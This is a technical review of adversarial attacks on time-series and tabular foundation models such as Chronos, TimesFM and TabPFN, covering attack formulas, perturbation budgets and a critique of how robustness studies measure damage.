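# Adversarial robustness of foundation models for time series, tables and other numerical data, and whether defences carry over from images and text

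## Foundation models for numbers and the idea of an adversarial example

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on a large and varied dataset (pretraining) and that other people then use for many tasks, often with no further training. The most familiar ones handle text and images, but some now handle numbers. A time series foundation model takes the past values of some quantity, such as the load on a power grid, and forecasts the next ones, even for a series it was not trained on. A tabular foundation model takes a table in which some rows have labels, such as whether a loan defaulted, and predicts the labels of other rows.

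A small change to the input of an image or text neural network can make the output badly wrong if the change is chosen for its effect on the network. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have worked on attacks and defences for images for more than a decade, but the work on foundation models that read numbers is recent. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first comprehensive measurement of the problem in pretrained forecasters. How far the results for images and text apply to these models depends partly on how they process numbers.

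### How a forecaster reads a series

The past values that a forecaster reads are its context, and the future steps it predicts are its horizon. Series come in very different units, so the first step is normalisation. The original Chronos, Amazon's forecaster, divides every value by the mean absolute value of the context,

$$s = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |x_i|,$$

where $C$ is the number of past values. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, chose this scaling because it leaves zeros at zero, and a zero often means something (no sales that day, no solar power at night). Its successor instead subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large values, as Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, explain. A spike 20 standard deviations above the mean enters the network as about 3.7. In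 both versions the scale comes from the context itself, so a change to one past value slightly shifts the normalised form of all the others.

Next, the data must be converted into tokens, the units on which a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) operates. A series of real numbers has no natural equivalent of the words and word pieces that serve as tokens in text. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, identifies two main ways to construct tokens from such a series.

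The original Chronos sorts each scaled value into one of a fixed set of bins and treats the bin number as a word. By default, the bins run from about $-15s$ to $15s$, with centres $30s/(B-1)$ apart for $B$ bins, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025). The released models have roughly 4,000 bins, so neighbouring centres are about 0.7% of $s$ apart. A change that keeps a value in the same bin is therefore lost, apart from its small effect on $s$, but an equally small change produces a different token if it crosses a bin edge.

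TimesFM (from Google) and Moirai (from Salesforce) use patches instead. A patch is a run of consecutive values (32 in the newest TimesFM) that a small network maps to a single vector. This process doesn't round the values, so even a tiny change to one of them can alter the vector.

The transformer then combines the tokens by attention. For each token it computes weights over the other tokens it may look at, and returns a weighted average of vectors derived from them:

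$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are learned linear projections of the tokens, $d_k$ is the width of the key vectors in $K$, and the softmax turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that sum to one. Attention recomputes its weights for every input, whereas a classical regression applies the same coefficients to every series. Altering an input value therefore changes both what the model averages and how much weight each part of the history receives.

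The last step is the forecast. The first TimesFM, described in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), produces a single number for each future step (a point forecast). The first Chronos samples one token at a time to build a possible future, and repeats this to get a range of futures. Newer models mostly output quantiles directly. The 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the same shift to quantiles in the Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM families in *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting*.

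Several of the newest releases have also converged on predicting quantiles. Chronos-2 (October 2025, 120 million parameters) replaced bins with patches and outputs 21 quantiles. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster that predicts quantiles and processes the series strictly from past to future. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a 330-million-parameter model, released in August 2026, that forecasts several related series together and fills in the whole horizon in one pass, with nine quantiles per step. Mistral's *Timestral* (October 2026) is the most recent, and its 209-million-parameter version leads three public forecasting benchmarks. Attack results on older models may not apply to these releases. Zhang and colleagues ran their attacks in 2025, before TimesFM-3 and Timestral existed, and a finding about the earlier, binned Chronos need not hold for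 Chronos-2.

### How a tabular model predicts from labelled rows

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples by adjusting its weights, and then sees new rows one at a time. A tabular foundation model keeps its weights fixed and reads the labelled rows as part of its input. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the prediction as

$$q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}),$$

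a probability for the unknown label $y_{\text{test}}$, given the new row $x_{\text{test}}$ and the whole labelled table $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$. The name for this is in-context learning. The model acquires the ability in pretraining, from artificial datasets (about 35 million of them for TabICLv2). Each time, it sees some rows with labels and others without, and training penalises it by $-\log q_\theta$ of the true answer.

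*TabPFN-3* (2026), from the company Prior Labs, gives the clearest account of the steps, which it adapts from TabICL. The network first processes each column separately, so that each cell's representation reflects how the values in its column are distributed. It then compresses each row into a single vector. Finally the vectors of the unlabelled rows attend to those of the labelled rows. For classification the output is, in simplified form,

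$$p = \sum_{n} \alpha_n\, y_n,$$

where $y_n$ is the label of labelled row $n$ and $\alpha_n$ is the attention that the new row pays to it. This amounts to a soft vote among the nearest neighbours. If a loan application puts weight 0.5 and 0.3 on two past loans that defaulted, and 0.2 on one that the borrower repaid, the predicted chance of default is 0.8. So an attacker has two places to interfere: the new row, or the labelled rows that do the voting.

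The current versions are TabICLv2 (February 2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), which accepts up to a million rows. Google's TabFM (June 2026) is a rival. For each cell, TabPFN-3.5 adds the value's rank within its column, along with sine and cosine terms, which pick up small differences better than the raw number does. This improves accuracy, but it might also help an attacker who makes small changes to the data, though that is a guess from the design and not a measured result. The line between tabular and time-series models is blurry, since TabPFN-3.5 also forecasts time series and on one benchmark beats an earlier TabPFN version specialised for forecasting.

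### Attacks, and two formulas for finding them

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for its input and $\delta$ for the change. An adversarial perturbation is a $\delta$ that makes the output wrong, or steers it, while staying within a perturbation budget: a limit on how large the change may be and how many values it may touch. Zhang and colleagues put the attacker's problem for forecasters in one line,

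$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \sigma \cdot \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes that the budget allows, $\mathcal{L}$ is a measure of forecast error and $y$ is a reference series.

With $\sigma = +1$ the attack is untargeted, and the attacker wants the output to be as wrong as possible. The true future is unknown at the time of the attack, so Zhang and colleagues use the model's own clean forecast as $y$ and push the output away from it. With $\sigma = -1$ the attack is targeted, and $y$ is the forecast the attacker wants, such as the clean forecast flipped upside down, scaled, or with a steady drift added. For many purposes a targeted attack is more worrying, because a human reader who would reject an absurd forecast will accept one that drifts plausibly upwards.

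A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the error responds to a small change in each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. White-box access is a realistic assumption for Timestral, TimesFM-3 and TabPFN-3.5 because anyone can download their weights.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

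$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big).$$

It moves every input value by the full allowance $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the error. (A targeted attack reverses the sign.) This would be the best possible choice if the model were linear. Real models curve, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

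$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta^{k})\big)\Big), \qquad g(\delta) = \sigma\cdot\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big).$$

The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ brings each result back within the budget. If the only limit is that no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the projection clips every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

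When $y$ is a forecaster's own clean forecast, the error is zero at $\delta = 0$, which is its minimum, and the gradient of the squared error is also zero there. An untargeted attack using these formulas therefore has to start from a small random $\delta$, because it would never move from $\delta = 0$.

Both methods need usable gradients. A black-box attacker can estimate them by slightly changing one value at a time and watching the output, or can skip them and run a query attack, trying successive changes and keeping only those that make the output worse. None of these attacks touches the training process, which an attacker must interfere with to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern.

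### Why noise tests do not settle the matter

Developers of forecasters care about messy data, but being able to handle it does not protect a model against attack, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a forecaster adds up 400 past values, each with a weight of $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and each value may move by 0.1. If the values move up or down at random, the errors largely cancel, and the forecast typically changes by $0.1 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.02$. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can move every value in the harmful direction and change the forecast by $0.1 \times 0.01 \times 400 = 0.4$, which is twenty times as much. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so in this toy case the gap widens as the context gets longer. Transformers are not linear, and the ratio for a real model will differ, but a model can pass every test with random noise and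 still fail badly under attack.

Missing data is even less like an adversarial example. Timestral can hide stretches of the series during training so that the model learns to handle gaps. Chronos-2 receives a mask that marks which values are present, and TabPFN-3 receives a similar flag for each empty cell. In each case the model gets an explicit signal that something is absent, but a value altered by an attacker has no such flag and looks like any other observation.

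### The history in images and language

Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in image classifiers in 2013. They found changes to a photograph, too faint for a person to notice, that made a network assign it to the wrong class. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method the following year and proposed training on the attacked images. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this defence its standard form, with PGD as the attack. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, state it as

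$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} \; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part finds a damaging perturbation of each training example within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the perturbed example. This method, called adversarial training, takes a lot of computation because every weight update needs an attack first. Image models trained this way also often lose some accuracy on clean inputs.

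Language models have a similar problem. Attackers can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so they replace whole words with others that keep the meaning. One such attack, cited by Liu and colleagues, cut the language model BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95.6% to 6.8%. By 2023, researchers had found strings of characters that, when added to a request, made chatbots answer questions they would otherwise refuse.

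Adversarial training has made image classifiers more robust but has not solved the problem. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues scaled it up and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs on which ordinary classifiers score close to 100% without an attack. The record is worse for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, some of which train the model on attacks. They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. This is a good reason to distrust any defence that only its inventors have attacked, including defences for numerical data.

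### Three things that "the defence transfers" can mean

If someone reports that a defence from images transfers to time series, they could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Method transfer means that the procedure works when someone runs it again, from the start, on another kind of data. Liu and colleagues did this with adversarial training. Since words are discrete, they perturbed the vectors that represent the words inside the network, using a single gradient step, and penalised the model when its output changed. Each training step took about 1.5 times as long. The method survived the move, but its side effects did not stay the same. On the question-answering test SQuAD 1.1, BERT's score on ordinary questions rose from 88.5 to 90.8, where the experience with images would have suggested a fall. (Ordinary training for a comparable time reached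 89.6.)

Domain transfer means that a model made robust on one dataset remains robust on different data of the same kind. The same study offers a partial example. After adversarial pretraining on Wikipedia text, the model did better on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test whose passages contain misleading sentences. The example is only partial because those sentences are fixed in advance. An attacker with access to the new model's gradients could search for more damaging ones, which would be a much harder test. For a forecaster, a test of domain transfer might involve adversarial training on electricity data, then an attack on the model's forecasts of hospital admissions.

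Weight transfer, the most ambitious of the three, would mean that robust weights learned on one kind of data stay robust when reused on another. In the original Chronos paper, Ansari and colleagues describe GPT4TS, which feeds patches of a time series to the language model GPT-2 and retrains only its position embeddings and normalisation layers for each task. Most of the forecaster's weights therefore come from text. However, GPT4TS started from ordinary GPT-2 weights, so there was no robustness to carry over. Testing weight transfer would require adapting an adversarially trained GPT-2 in the same way and attacking the resulting forecaster.

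## What counts as a small change to a numeric sequence

With photographs, researchers usually call a perturbation small if a person can't see it. This test doesn't carry over well to numbers. An engineer may look at a plot of the load on a power grid, but often a program passes the readings straight to the forecasting model and nobody looks at them. Numeric data therefore needs a different definition of "small", and a change that is small under one possible definition can be large under another.

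One option is to count a change as small if it is within the sensor's normal error. If a thermometer is accurate to half a degree, a change of 0.3 degrees in one reading is indistinguishable from ordinary error. But an attacker who raised 100 readings by 0.3 degrees each would be easy to catch with a second thermometer, because if the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the mean of 100 readings is typically off by only about 0.05 degrees.

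Another is plausibility. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, point out that many series have a fixed pattern, such as a daily cycle, and that a perturbation which breaks the pattern may give the attack away. A series also has far fewer values than an image has pixels, so there is less room to hide. Physical limits are stricter still: demand for water can't be negative, and a solar panel produces nothing at midnight. (Tables add rules that link one column to another.)

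What counts as a small change also depends on which values the attacker can alter. Someone who controls one smart meter can make it report any number but can't alter the readings from the meter next door. Someone who intercepts the data on the way to a forecasting service can change every value, and needs to keep the changes small only if somebody checks the data.

Comparing an attack with random noise avoids some of these difficulties, because it separates the damage caused by the choice of change from the damage caused by its size. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu et al. made this comparison on forecasters built from language models and on TimeGPT, a commercial time series foundation model, and found that their attacks did far more harm than random noise. The comparison does not settle how large a change to allow.

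### The budget in the main study of foundation models

Zhang and colleagues set their perturbation budget with two numbers, $r$ and $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the context, $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the values that change, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change. In the main tests $L$ is 128, and $r$ and $\epsilon$ each take the values 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At $r = 0.25$ the attacker may change 32 of the 128 values, which can be chosen in about $10^{30}$ ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the attacker change the most recent values by default, rather than search for the best set.

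A fixed $\epsilon$ would be huge for one series and negligible for another, so they rescale it:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon \cdot \text{var}(x).$$

Limiting each change to $\epsilon$ times the variance looks like a mistake. Variance has squared units, so rescaling a series changes how far its values may move relative to its standard deviation. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so each value may move by 50, or five standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and each value may move by 0.005, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would set the limit at half a standard deviation in both cases.

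The experiments may not have followed the rule literally. One of the eight datasets counts births in the United States, about 10,000 a day. If the standard deviation is, say, 1,000 births, the variance is 1,000,000, so even $\epsilon = 0.25$ would let the attacker change a single day's count by 250,000. Yet PGD raised the error of one forecaster, UniTS, by only 6% on this dataset, which is hard to believe of an attack with that much freedom. A small step size is unlikely to be the explanation. The attack's 300 steps of 0.05 add up to only 15 births, and a change that small could hardly have caused the thirtyfold rise in TimesFM's error on the same data. The results fit better if the code standardised each series first, making the variance and the standard deviation both equal to 1, but this is my inference.

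 Zhang and colleagues do not mention such a step, and describe the perturbations as changes to the raw inputs.

In the abstract of the December 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues call the budgets "normalized, sparsity-aware" but don't give a formula, so it is still unclear from the abstract how the budgets were calculated. Every model had the same budget on a given dataset, so comparisons between models on one dataset are still fair, though comparisons across datasets are less reliable.

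Even with the standard deviation in place of the variance, these budgets allow large changes. A smooth daily cycle that swings 10 units either side of its mean has a standard deviation of about 7. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, every value may therefore move by 3.5 units, which would be noticeable in a plot of the series.

### Other rules, and how far apart they are

Attacks on smaller forecasters, each trained for one dataset, have used other limits. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, let each value change by up to 10%. Feng and colleagues normalise the series and allow a change of 0.25. Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, rescale the data to the range 0 to 1 and test changes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15.

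To show how much these rules differ, we can apply them to a household whose electricity use averages 2 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a range from 0 to 5.

| Rule | Setting | Largest change to a reading of 2 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, data in kilowatts | ε = 0.5 | 0.125 kW |
| Zhang and colleagues, data in watts | ε = 0.5 | 125 kW |
| Su and colleagues | 10% of the value | 0.2 kW |
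| Feng and colleagues | 0.25 standard deviations | 0.125 kW |
| Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues | 0.10 of the range | 0.5 kW |

The percentage rule is also flawed, because it depends on where zero lies. It allows a change of 2 degrees to a temperature of 20 °C, but 29 degrees if the same temperature is recorded in kelvin. It also forbids any change to a value of zero. That is sensible for solar power at night, but less so for standardised data, where zero is the average. The size of the errors that Su and colleagues report suggests that their data were standardised, in which case their attacker could barely change readings near the average.

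The figure for Feng and colleagues assumes that the limit applies to each value separately, as the clipping step in their algorithm implies. Their formula instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes). Changing 100 values by 0.25 each would satisfy the per-value limit, but the perturbation would have a length of 2.5, ten times what the formula allows.

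### One timestamp, many inputs

A forecaster in regular use makes a new forecast every hour or day, and its context moves forward a little each time. If it forecasts hourly from a context of 96 hourly values, the reading from noon on Monday appears in 96 successive inputs.

Standard attacks treat each input separately, as they would separate photographs, so they may raise the noon reading in one input and lower the same noon reading in the next. An attacker who tampers with a sensor or a stored record can't do this, because the reading has only one value. An attacker who intercepts every request to a forecasting service could in principle send a different history each time, but a service that kept earlier requests could detect the contradiction. Consistency between inputs doesn't matter when the attack targets a single forecast.

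Su and colleagues propose a remedy, which is to choose one change $p_t$ for each timestamp $t$ and use it in every input that contains $t$. Their attack starts by cutting the perturbed series into overlapping inputs and computing the gradient of the error for each of them. It then adds up the gradients that belong to the same timestamp,

$$g_t = \sum_{i \,:\, t \in \text{input } i} \nabla_{v_t}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

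where $v_t$ is the value at time $t$ and $\delta_i$ is the part of the perturbation that falls within input $i$. Each $p_t$ moves by a tenth of its allowance in the direction that raises the total error, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and the attack clips it to the 10% limit. After ten rounds it stops. The cost is similar to that of PGD, since each round needs one gradient computation per input.

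They tested the attack on four small forecasters with different architectures (none of them a foundation model) and three datasets. With full access to the model, the attack raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. PGD under the same constraint raised it by 4.6%, 5.4% and 1.9%. When the attacker computed the perturbation on one model and used it on the other three, the average increases were 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1%.

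The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD. To make the older attacks satisfy the constraint, Su and colleagues ran them on each input separately and then, for each timestamp, picked one of the conflicting changes at random. This random selection removes much of the perturbation's coordination, and on the traffic data PGD made one of the models slightly more accurate. A better test would compare the summed gradients with another attack designed for the constraint.

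These increases are also far smaller than the worst ones that Zhang and colleagues report for foundation models, but the constraint may not explain all of the difference, because the models, budgets and data also differ. Zhang and colleagues attack each input separately, so their results show what an attacker can do to individual forecasts, and may overstate what someone could do to a long run of forecasts by tampering with a sensor.

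### Attacks in real time

Su and colleagues' attack is consistent over time, but nobody could carry it out live. To choose the change for noon on Monday, it uses the true values that the model was trying to predict and gradients from inputs that extend as far as Friday, neither of which a live attacker would have.

INTARG, the attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues, is designed for this situation. The attacker knows the model's weights but sees only a rolling buffer of recent data, and strikes at fewer than 10% of time steps. The target is a small convolutional network that predicts household electricity use one step ahead. Alongside it, a second component produces a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. The attacker records the width $W_t$ of the interval at each step and attacks when

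$$W_t \ge T_t,$$

where $T_t$ is a high quantile of the recent widths. For an attack rate of 10%, it is the 90% quantile. The threshold therefore adjusts when the data become more or less volatile.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report that the model's error under INTARG is up to 2.42 times as high as under an attack made at a similar rate that ignores the interval width. The 2.42 is not a multiple of the model's clean error. They count the error only at the steps that they attack.

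The INTARG paper describes a wide interval as a sign of high confidence, but a wide interval normally means the model is unsure. INTARG therefore picks the moments that are hardest to forecast, when the error would have been high anyway. The results on one of the datasets fit this explanation. When the size of a one-step gradient attack tripled from 0.05 to 0.15, the error under the ordinary attack roughly doubled, from 0.117 to 0.237, but under INTARG it rose only from 0.253 to 0.297. This suggests that much of INTARG's error was there before the attack. The clean error at the same steps would show how much, but the paper doesn't report it.

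It is also unclear whether INTARG keeps a reading's value consistent across overlapping inputs. It perturbs the input at the chosen steps and leaves the input at other steps clean, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues do not say whether an altered reading stays altered in the buffer. If it doesn't, a reading could change at one step and revert at the next, which is the contradiction Su and colleagues set out to remove.

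### Attacks on the frequency content

A limit on how much each value can change does not restrict the shape of the perturbation. Adding 0.2 to every reading and alternately adding and subtracting 0.2 both satisfy a limit of 0.2, but the second makes a smooth series jagged, which is much easier to notice.

Frequencies give a way to measure this. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a series of $T$ values as a sum of waves,

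$$F_k = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t / T},$$

where the size of $F_k$ shows how strongly the series oscillates at $k$ cycles per window. Trends and seasons appear mainly at low $k$, and abrupt changes at high $k$.

Fre-CW, the attack by Feng and colleagues, adapts a method that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed for images. Instead of following only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, it directly minimises a loss. One part of the loss covers the values themselves: the size of the perturbation $r$, plus the squared distance between the forecast and the attacker's target $y'$. The other part makes the same two comparisons between frequencies,

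$$L_{\text{freq}} = \big|\mathcal{F}(x+r) - \mathcal{F}(x)\big| + \big|\mathcal{F}(f(x+r)) - \mathcal{F}(y')\big|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the normalised transform. The first term discourages changes to the rhythm of the input, and the second pulls the rhythm of the forecast towards the target. This is only a penalty, so the attack can still distort the frequencies if the gain is large enough.

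Feng and colleagues tested it on six datasets with two small forecasters, the transformer PatchTST and the linear model DLinear. On PatchTST, averaged over the datasets, replacing PGD with the direct method reduced the mean absolute error between the forecast and the target by about 0.030, and the frequency terms reduced it by another 0.011. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better optimiser.

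The target is odd, though. It is $y' = y + 0.1|y|$, where $y$ appears to be the true future, since the unattacked forecasts start much further from $y'$ than a tenth of a typical value. An attacker wouldn't know the true future, and a forecast that moves towards a target so close to it may well become more accurate. The experiment shows that small changes can steer these models, but it gives little evidence of how much harm they would do.

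### Measuring the damage

The size of the change is only half of the matter, since a study also needs a measure of its effect. Zhang and colleagues use relative error deviation. For an untargeted attack it is

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{adv}} - E_{\text{raw}}}{E_{\text{raw}} + \varepsilon},$$

where $E_{\text{raw}}$ is the forecast error before the attack, $E_{\text{adv}}$ is the error after it, and $\varepsilon$ is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the error has doubled. The error is usually the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute true values, so that 0.02 means about 2%.

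Dividing the increase in error by the clean error makes accurate models look fragile. If an attack raises the error from 0.02 to 0.04, the score is 1. If it raises the error from 0.50 to 0.75, the score is only 0.5, although the added error is more than twelve times as large. This affects comparisons on real data. TimesFM has a clean error of 0.02 on the births data and 0.91 on a set of business IT measurements, so an extra error of 0.1 would score 5 on the first and 0.11 on the second. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also plot absolute error against budget size.

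The reference for the error is also unclear. The untargeted attacks push the output away from the model's own clean forecast, and the written procedure scores the error against that same forecast. Taken literally, the procedure would make $E_{\text{raw}}$ zero, and the score would be $E_{\text{adv}}$ divided by an arbitrary tiny number.

The published scores can't come from that calculation, because one of them is −0.01 and an error that starts at zero can't fall. Zhang and colleagues also write of errors "up to 50 times higher than clean performance", which makes sense only if the clean forecast has some error. Almost certainly, then, the attack pushes the forecast away from the clean one, but the score compares both with the actual values.

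This reading makes the scores meaningful, but an attack can change the output a lot and still get a low score. Suppose the true value is 100, the clean forecast is 110 and the attacked forecast is 90. The attack has moved the forecast by 20, but the error is still 10, so the score is zero.

For targeted attacks, the numerator becomes $E_{\text{raw}} - E_{\text{adv}}$, and error is measured against the attacker's target. The maximum score is 1, which means that the forecast has reached the target, whereas untargeted scores have no upper limit. A score of 0.8 can therefore be a near-total success for a targeted attack, but for an untargeted attack it means that the error has not quite doubled.

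The targeted score also penalises narrow targets. Suppose an attack shifts all 48 steps of a forecast up by half a unit. If the attacker wanted to raise every step by one unit, the attack has covered half the distance and scores 0.5. If the attacker wanted to raise only the last 12 steps by one unit, the average distance from the target rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so the score is −1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to change the overall shape of a forecast than one segment of it. They may be right, but some of the gap would appear even if the models responded identically to both targets.

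The main scores are averages over all 16 combinations of $r$ and $\epsilon$, from changing a quarter of the values by the smallest size to changing every value by the largest. Such an average is useful for ranking models, but a few large budgets can dominate it, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a small change is enough.

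## Why the weakness might carry over, and why it might not

There was a case for expecting pretrained forecasters and tabular models to be vulnerable before anyone attacked one. It has three premises:

1. A model trained for low average error responds to many parts of its input at once, and an attacker can make these responses add up.
2. Developers train numeric foundation models for low average error too, and build them from transformers, like language models and many image models.
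3. The inputs are continuous numbers, and outsiders can often tamper with them.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. This premise is also the hardest to carry over from images, because whether it holds depends on how many inputs a model has and how heavily it weights them.

### Adding up small responses

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early explanations blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average size $m$, and every input may change by $\epsilon$, the output can change by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. As evidence, the paper reports that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as if it were linear, still made one image network misclassify 89.4%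 of handwritten digits.

The toy forecaster with 400 weights of size 0.01 was vulnerable for this reason. The table compares two more forecasters of this kind, whose weights are all 0.05 or −0.05, with some simpler ones. It shows how far each forecast moves when every input changes by 0.1.

| Forecaster | Worst direction | Random signs (typical) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 weights of size 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.057 |
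| 512 weights of size 0.05 | 2.56 | 0.113 |
| Repeats the last value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the last 128 values | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Straight line fitted to 128 values, one step ahead | 0.17 | 0.018 |

The 128-weight forecaster is less sensitive to noise than repeating the last value, but more than six times as sensitive to an attack. Independent noise in the readings adds to the average squared error in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.32 for the forecaster and 1 for the last-value rule. An attacker's gain depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 6.4 for the forecaster and 1 for the last-value rule. Training for low average error can easily produce such a model, because nothing in ordinary training penalises a large sum of absolute weights.

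*SIFT* (2026), which proposes a way to fine-tune pretrained forecasters, reports that learned perturbations changed the forecasts of a fine-tuned version of UniTS much more than random noise of the same size did.

The table also shows that having many inputs isn't enough to amplify a change. If each of 128 values changes by at most 0.1, their mean can't move by more than 0.1, because its weights are all positive and add up to 1. To amplify a change, a forecaster has to subtract one part of the history from another, as it does when it extrapolates a trend. The 128-weight forecaster could have 74 positive weights and 54 negative ones that also add up to 1, so that raising the whole series by some amount raises the forecast by the same amount. Whether real forecasters are closer to the first row of the table or the last would have to be tested.

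### Longer inputs, smaller weights

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, while the context in most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues has 128. If vulnerability grew in proportion to the number of inputs, forecasting models would be much less vulnerable than image models.

The worst-case change probably grows more slowly than that. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the original argument overlooked how weights shrink as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. Developers normally start training with weights of typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so that signals keep their strength from layer to layer. The worst-case change then grows like $d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \sqrt{d}$. In the example, going from 128 inputs to 512 would halve the weights to 0.025, and the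 worst-case shift would double to 1.28 instead of reaching 2.56. For a longer context to add no vulnerability, the weights would have to shrink like $1/d$. The weights of the fitted straight line do this, and its worst case is still about 0.17 with 512 values.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the rule on trained networks. They enlarged small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but sensitivity grew with $\sqrt{d}$. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size but lowered accuracy somewhat. Copying pixels resembles recording a slowly changing series every minute instead of every hour, which adds almost no information but gives an attacker sixty times as many values to alter.

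Real photographs show a similar but weaker trend. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) attacked networks trained on the same pictures at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell as the images grew, by about 6-fold on one dataset and more than 20-fold on another. Taking the square root, the change per pixel fell by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.5, whereas the $\sqrt{d}$ rule would give 6.2. Even the smallest images have 12,288 values, 96 times as many as a context of 128, so extending the trend to forecasters is guesswork.

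The same study casts doubt on a more ambitious theory. Several theorists have proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, provided that each class spreads smoothly over the space of possible inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes occupy tiny regions instead. With the values they measured, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution, and the study leaves the cause open.

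Forecasters have fewer inputs than image classifiers, but researchers allow larger changes to each input, which makes up for much of the difference in vulnerability. A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 24 times as many values as a context of 128, so under the $\sqrt{d}$ rule an image classifier would be about five times as vulnerable to changes of the same size. The usual limit for small photographs is 8/255 of the pixel range, or about 0.16 standard deviations if the standard deviation is a fifth of the range. Half a standard deviation, which is one reading of Zhang and colleagues' $\epsilon = 0.5$, is about three times as large.

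The number of input values varies even more for tables. A loan application with 20 columns gives an attacker very few values to change, but a tabular foundation model also reads the labelled rows, and 1,000 of those contain 20,000 values.

### What sharing the transformer adds

The theorems of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cover plain feedforward networks, not transformers. In a patch-based forecaster, a longer context adds tokens but doesn't change the number of inputs to each first-layer neuron. The effect of a longer context on robustness therefore depends on how attention responds to more tokens.

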